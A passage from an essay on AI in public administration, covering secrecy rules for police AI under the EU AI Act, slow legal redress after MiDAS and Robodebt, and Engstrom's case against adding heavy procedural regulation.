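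Police and immigration agencies have to disclose even less. The AI Act puts their high-risk systems in a part of the EU's register that the public can't see, and it doesn't apply to systems used only for national security. British police can withhold some of the safeguards for automated decisions if applying them would harm an investigation, but a person then has to reconsider the decision. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a suspect who learns about an investigation may destroy evidence. Publishing a tool's overall error rate wouldn't alert a suspect, so this is a much weaker reason for hiding it.

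Even people who can prove their case may wait years. The Idaho lawsuit took four years to reach its main ruling, and Robodebt's victims were still waiting for compensation more than six years after the scheme ended. Someone who can't pay next month's rent without benefits needs the agency to keep paying during the appeal.

Individual challenges to benefit decisions also do little to fix faults that affect everybody, as Engstrom points out. If the agent misread a rule about seasonal wages, a tribunal could restore one woman's benefit while the agent kept making the same mistake in other cases.

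### Can procedure keep useful tools from the public?

Engstrom nevertheless argues mainly against adding much more regulation. AI can correct errors and bias as well as cause them, he writes, and new procedures can paralyse a government that is already too cautious. Wealthy and well-organised groups are also better at exploiting procedural rights than the people those rights are meant to protect. A rule defined broadly enough to cover crude systems like MiDAS may also cover almost everything a modern government does. He would rather adapt ordinary administrative law to the new tools.

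Delay can harm people. Suppose an agency decides a million claims a year and gets 6% of them wrong, and an agent would reduce this to 4%. Each year the agency spends on paperwork before launching the agent leaves 20,000 people with avoidable wrong decisions. But the agency can't know the agent would achieve this until it has tested it, and Robodebt's designers also expected large benefits from moving quickly. The argument against delay is therefore much stronger when applied to forms and sign-offs than to trials.

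The EU's categories are a better example for Engstrom's side. Under the Commission's guidance, software that invites people to a cancer screening is high-risk if it also checks whether they are eligible. An agent that reread refused applications to find people who should have been paid would probably be high-risk too, because it would evaluate eligibility. Its supplier would face much the same duties as the supplier of an agent that recommends stopping benefits, even though the first agent's false alarms would do far less harm.
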